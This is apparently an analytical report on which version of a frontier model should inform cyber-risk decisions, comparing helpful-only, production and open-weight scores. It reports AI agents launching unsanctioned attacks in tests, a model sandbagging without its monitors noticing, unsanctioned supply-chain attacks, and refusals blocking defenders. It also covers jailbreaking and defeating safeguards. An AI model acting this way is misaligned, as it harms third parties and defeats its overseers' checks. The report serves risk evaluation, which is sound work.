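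Verification can work well when it is already in place, as the jump in Sol's Cybench score suggests. It is less useful to a company that has not been verified when it discovers a break-in. SANS, a security training organization, argues that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model the team has already tested, and recommends testing a capable open-weight model in advance. Arranging verified access beforehand would meet part of this objection, but developers can turn applicants down, and the data would still go to an outside provider.

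### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something happens. Attackers do pose as authorized testers, agents do attack real systems during exercises, and safeguards do block people who are responding to an attack. How often any of this happens is a different matter, as the rates for unsanctioned attacks in tests without classifiers show:

| Source | Share of runs |
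|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review, several models | 6 of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's ranges, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43, or about 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's simulated replication, Mythos 5 | about 4 in 5 |

The conditions differ far more than the definitions, which differ somewhat. Most runs in the first review probably never had both a working internet connection and a task that had gone wrong. In the replication, every run had a task with no permitted solution, and an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour. None of these figures is an estimate for ordinary use, where users seldom ask for an attack and the classifiers are on.

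The defenders' reports give no total to compare refusals against, so they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. A security team whose model answered every question has little reason to write about it, so published accounts will overrepresent refusals. Bianco advises teams to record their refusal rates, which would help if enough of them published the results along with the kinds of request involved.

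The espionage campaign shows that attackers falsely claim permission, but only the experiments compare how agents respond with and without such claims. In tests by Luo and colleagues, presenting the task as a competition was enough to make several agents more willing to start an attack. The effect could be larger in real use, because an attacker can change the story after each refusal, while these tests used fixed prompts. It could also be smaller, because a developer can ban an account after a suspicious pattern of requests, as Anthropic eventually did in the espionage case.

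## Which version's score should inform which risk judgment

The public version of Claude Fable 5 solved none of its Cybench runs, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights, wrote working Firefox exploits in most of its attempts. Both results are accurate, and which one to rely on depends on the decision, such as whether to release such a model or whom to give it to. Using the least restricted version's score can be justified because safeguards can fail, and using the production version's score can be justified because that version is what most attackers can reach. A third option is to use both scores and measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards that separate the two versions.

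### The case for testing without safeguards

The argument for the least restricted version has four premises:

1. Safeguards can fail.
2. Some people never face them, such as vetted customers and the developer's own staff.
3. Someone could steal the model's weights and run them without any filter.
4. A developer can't decide whether a model needs safeguards by looking at a score that already includes their effect.

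The fourth premise is the strongest because it would hold even if safeguards never failed. Suppose a filter blocks every exploit-writing task in a test, so the model scores zero. A developer who took that score as a measure of danger might conclude that the filter was unnecessary and remove it, which would give the public the ability the filter had blocked.

There is good evidence for the other premises too. Computer Weekly reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. On theft, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a determined attempt by a sophisticated, well-funded state attacker could have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't think such attackers were prioritizing this. The statement was about biology, but an attacker who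 stole the weights would also get the model's hacking ability.

The policies of three leading developers broadly follow this reasoning. Anthropic's published hacking scores for Mythos 5 all came from tests with safeguards off, because it considers the underlying model's ability "most relevant to our risk assessment". It adds that vetted customers get that ability anyway. For other subjects, Anthropic used Mythos 5 when it wanted to know about the model's ability and Fable 5 when it wanted to know about the public's experience of it.

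OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has the most specific wording, says that tests should approximate everything the attackers OpenAI is worried about could get out of the model. Testers therefore use the strongest settings, the best available agent software and a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", even if OpenAI has to make that version specially. OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do, since better techniques may appear later. It assesses safeguards in a separate report, which also estimates the remaining risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

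Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical levels of ability as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Google assesses this inherent risk first, then the residual risk, for which it can use tests of the model with its safeguards on. Google counts safety training as a mitigation, which implies that testers should judge the critical levels without trained refusals. But its instructions for measuring ability mention only agent software, computing power and "other augmentations", so a tester could follow them with a model that still declines some tasks.

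### Problems with an unrestricted score

Removing a model's refusals may also change its skill. Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for some biology tests. It expected that version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's but never compared the two directly. Similar abilities are plausible for two versions of the same model, but not guaranteed. A control with ordinary coding tasks, like the one David and Gervais used, would show whether the helpful-only version had lost skill.

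A version with classifiers off avoids this problem, but the model may still refuse. Refusals can't raise a score, so they matter only if the model falls short of a threshold.

GPT-6 Astra reached its threshold, so the possibility that refusals lowered its score doesn't cast doubt on its Critical rating. OpenAI says that the published results reflect Daybreak Blue access, a restricted form of access that was then meant to allow more advanced security work than an ordinary account. OpenAI doesn't claim that this version had the negligible refusal rate described in the company's framework. If Astra had narrowly missed the threshold, results from this version would not have been enough to rule out a Critical rating.

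When a model scores below a risk threshold, the evaluator can estimate how well it might have done without refusals. The agent in the earlier example solved 40% of its runs and could have solved as many as 70%. If the threshold were 50%, its score would not show that its ability is below the threshold. OpenAI's framework already has a rule for suspected sandbagging that would also work for refusals. When testers can't overcome the sandbagging, they are supposed to use a conservative upper estimate of the model's true performance.

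Removing refusals doesn't remove the possibility of sandbagging either. OpenAI found that in adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing.

### The case for testing what the public gets

Risk analysts ask what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a hacking benchmark helps with the first question and only part of the second. Attackers adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more targets, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection, and a benchmark measures none of these. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, probably because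 the difficulty of writing the emails was not what had limited the criminals.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument supports testing the production version, though they don't specifically recommend it. Safeguards affect several of the factors they list. An attacker who has to reword requests and replace banned accounts needs more money and skill, and a score obtained without safeguards doesn't reflect that. If most attackers can reach only the production version, its score is the natural starting point for estimating how often people will misuse the model.

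However, some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote before the 2025 espionage campaign, in which a state-sponsored group had a public model do most of the hands-on work.

A more recent study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), shows how much public tools can do. It describes two rounds of tests at the research organization RAND. In the first, novices and more technical users had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag tasks with leading chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder tasks. The researchers later gave the same tasks to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the person running the agents only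 had to deal with stuck processes.

Both rounds used models available to the public, so the results are evidence about production versions. RAND's summary doesn't include refusal counts or describe how the researchers handled any refusals. But refusals can't have changed the second round's main finding and would at most have made the researchers try again, because the agents solved every task.

The second round also included no novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, which is reasonable given how simple the prompts were, but they didn't test it. One model also used progress that another model had left on the target, so at least one solution took less work than it would have from a clean start.

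The finding also does not carry over to public models with stricter filters. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 has no safeguards that block cyber requests, but Fable 5 does. In less than a year, what a novice could get from a public model went from very little to every task in RAND's set, and then came to depend on which model the novice picked.

### Problems with a production score

The production version's behavior depends on how people access it and who they are. When Fable 5's filter flags a request, Anthropic's web and desktop apps send it to Opus 4.8, but developers who connect to the model directly get a block by default. An attacker would choose whichever route gives more help. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high-risk, so a tester can measure only what users with the same flag status get.

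Production scores go out of date quickly too. Anthropic describes its Fable 5 safety results as a snapshot from early June 2026, because it updates filters and standing instructions on a different schedule from the models. A developer that relies on a production score needs to repeat the test whenever the safeguards change, as they did with Fable 5.2. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has to reassess a model if it changes the conditions of deployment so much that its earlier reports no longer apply, but a series of small filter adjustments might never trigger that rule.

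The most serious objection is that even if most attackers can use only the public version, the few with better access could do most of the damage. A production score also usually covers only plain requests.

### Measuring the effort it takes to defeat safeguards

To combine the two scores, testers also need to measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak, which works on most or all tasks, is more dangerous than one that works on a single task because the attacker only has to find it once. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

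AISI needed six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the method worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version held up. AISI's interim success with Fable 5 was narrower. It got answers to single questions within hours but did not get the model to complete long tasks reliably.

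AISI warns against comparing its times across models, so the results are more useful as minimums. In both cases, skilled people got harmful output from the public version within a working day.

Anthropic's own tests produced far fewer successes. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts on an Opus 4.8 model with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic estimates that these attempts took around 1,000 hours. They succeeded on two individual tasks and produced no universal jailbreak. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants had to complete whole tasks and couldn't automate their attacks, whereas AISI's first success was only on single questions. These differences could explain much of the gap.

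Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only model and ran it against several public versions. The attacker completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. This is a better comparison than the hours because the attacker and the tasks stayed the same. But it covers only short tasks and one attacker, built by Anthropic itself.

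None of these figures gives the probability that a real attacker will succeed. Only the first person to find a universal jailbreak has to put in the hours of expert work. If that person publishes the method, everyone else can use it until the developer fixes the problem. Anthropic expects its filters to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't expect them to be perfect. It plans to respond quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public, so the speed of that response is part of the safeguard, along with the filters.

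### Weighing the routes to a model

With these measurements, an evaluator can estimate how much ability a model makes available to attackers as a group:

average success = sum over all routes of (share of attackers using the route × success by that route)

Each attacker counts once, under the best route open to them. All the numbers below are invented. "Harm" is the damage from one successful attack, relative to the damage from a successful attack by someone who can only make plain requests.

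| Best route to the model | Share of attackers | Success rate | Harm | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests to the public version | 80% | 5% | 1 | 3% |
| Cover stories and repeated attempts | 15% | 15% | 2 | 3% |
| Defeating the safeguards | 4% | 45% | 20 | 25% |
| Misusing a vetted account | 0.9% | 60% | 50 | 19% |
| Stealing the weights | 0.1% | 70% | 1,000 | 49% |

The average success rate is 8.7%, which is much closer to the 5% for plain requests than to the 70% for the model without safeguards, so the production score is a fair guide to what a typical attacker can do. But it is a poor guide to harm, because in this example the one attacker in a thousand who steals the weights accounts for about half of the expected damage, and the 80% who make plain requests account for 3%.

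Small errors in the shares can therefore matter a lot. If 0.2% of attackers could steal the weights instead of 0.1%, the average success rate would barely change, but the total harm would rise by about half. A developer in this position would reduce harm more by protecting the weights than by making its filter stricter.

In the same example, suppose a jailbreak that anyone can use becomes public and lets the first two groups match the 45% success rate of attackers who defeat the safeguards themselves. The average would rise from 8.7% to 45% until the developer fixed the problem. If such a jailbreak worked for three days in every 60, the long-run average would be about 10.5%.

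Evaluators can measure the success rates by testing the production version for plain requests, its safeguards and the restricted-access version for the middle rows, and a helpful-only version for theft of the weights. Nobody has good figures for the shares or the harm, and a successful theft might go unnoticed. The calculation works best with a range of plausible numbers, to find out which would change the decision.

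Some attackers would also succeed without the model. A state agency that can steal the weights probably has skilled hackers already, so the damage the model adds is smaller than the total in the table. An evaluator who wants only the added risk should subtract the damage each group could do without the model.

### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the differences between the routes in the table mostly disappear. Anyone can then retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the developer's filters. Google notes that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguard built into a model or deployed with it. The stock version's refusal rate is therefore little help in judging the long-term risk of publishing the weights, although it does show how often the model refuses someone who downloads it and changes nothing.

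OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what its tests should include if it plans to release a model's weights. Fine-tuning can do more than remove refusals, since an attacker could also train the model on examples of hacking. An evaluator should try several methods and check each altered copy for damage, because a damaged copy would make the release look safer than it is.

The tests have to come before the release, because nobody can recall published weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model's hacking ability, as described in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, K3 completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated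 corporate network, in one of ten attempts after the testers gave it initial access. Moonshot later published the weights.

One success shows that K3 can complete such an attack. The one-in-ten rate is a weaker guide to what attackers will eventually achieve with it, because they can retrain the model and give it more attempts. AISI also planned to test K3 in the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were public. Those tests would help defenders prepare but would come too late to affect the release.

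Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models remain useful. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays near its current size, a filter on a new closed model can keep its level of hacking skill from ordinary attackers for roughly half a year, until they can get the same skill from open-weight models.

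In the invented example, suppose an unrestricted open-weight model gives any attacker a 20% success rate. People who made plain requests or used cover stories would switch to it, because they would succeed more often with it than with the closed model's public version. The closed model would then add only 1.4 percentage points to the average success rate, all from people who defeat the safeguards, misuse a vetted account or steal the weights.

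Developers can use this reasoning to justify weaker safeguards. Google lets its reviewers consider whether other public models are as capable and less protected, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. This last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but safeguards could still weaken step by step if several companies each stayed only slightly more protective than the least protective developer.

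### Use inside the company

A developer must make some safety decisions before a production version exists. On August 6, 2026, nearly a month before Astra's release, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company then tightened its internal security and paused any work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Only a test of the model's underlying ability could have informed that decision.

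Inside a company, the danger may come from the model itself, as it did when agents under test broke into real systems. An ability score shows how much damage such a model could do, but not how likely it is to try. OpenAI's test of whether models stray beyond their authorized target addresses that likelihood, and Astra never strayed. Safeguards can't explain this result, because they only observed and did not block anything, according to an account OpenAI published two days before Astra's release.

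AISI's findings in late September were less reassuring. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true if the scenarios differ enough. Together they suggest that a developer should test its internal version in several kinds of situation, with the safeguards set to observe without intervening. The developer should then test separately whether its monitors would have stopped the harmful actions.

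### Comparing developers

Comparisons between companies go wrong most easily when one model's score comes from its public version and the other's from a version with fewer restrictions. Comparing matching versions can also lead to the wrong conclusion. For example, AISI found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had similar hacking ability, with success rates of 71.4% and 68.6% on its hardest individual tasks, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 public, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could therefore have skipped the extra caution.

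That doesn't follow from the scores, which suggest that the two models would be about equally dangerous without safeguards. Whether a public release was wise depends on the safeguards, and AISI had defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and could not verify the repair. The same evidence could just as well mean that OpenAI released its model too early.

A fair comparison between companies needs two results for each, one measuring the model's hacking ability with as few refusals as possible and one measuring what the public version allows. The table applies the same approach to the other decisions.

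| Decision | Version to test | What else the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached a capability threshold? | Helpful-only, or classifiers-off with each refusal treated as a possible success | A check on harmless tasks that removing refusals did not reduce skill |
| Is it safe to release to the public? | Helpful-only or classifiers-off for ability, and production for what the safeguards block | The time needed to defeat the safeguards and the range of tasks this unlocks, measured again when they change |
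| Who should get vetted access? | The restricted-access version, at the exact tier on offer | The chance that someone misuses or steals an account, and the refusal rate on legitimate work |
| Is it safe to publish the weights? | Copies retrained to stop refusing and to hack better | Results before release, and the ability of open-weight models already available |
| Is it safe to use inside the company? | The version that staff and automated systems will run, plus helpful-only for the worst case | Tests of unsanctioned behaviour with safeguards only observing, and separate tests of the monitors |
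| Which developer's model is more dangerous? | The same type of version from each developer, ideally both production and helpful-only | Identical tasks, prompts and budgets, with refusals reported separately |
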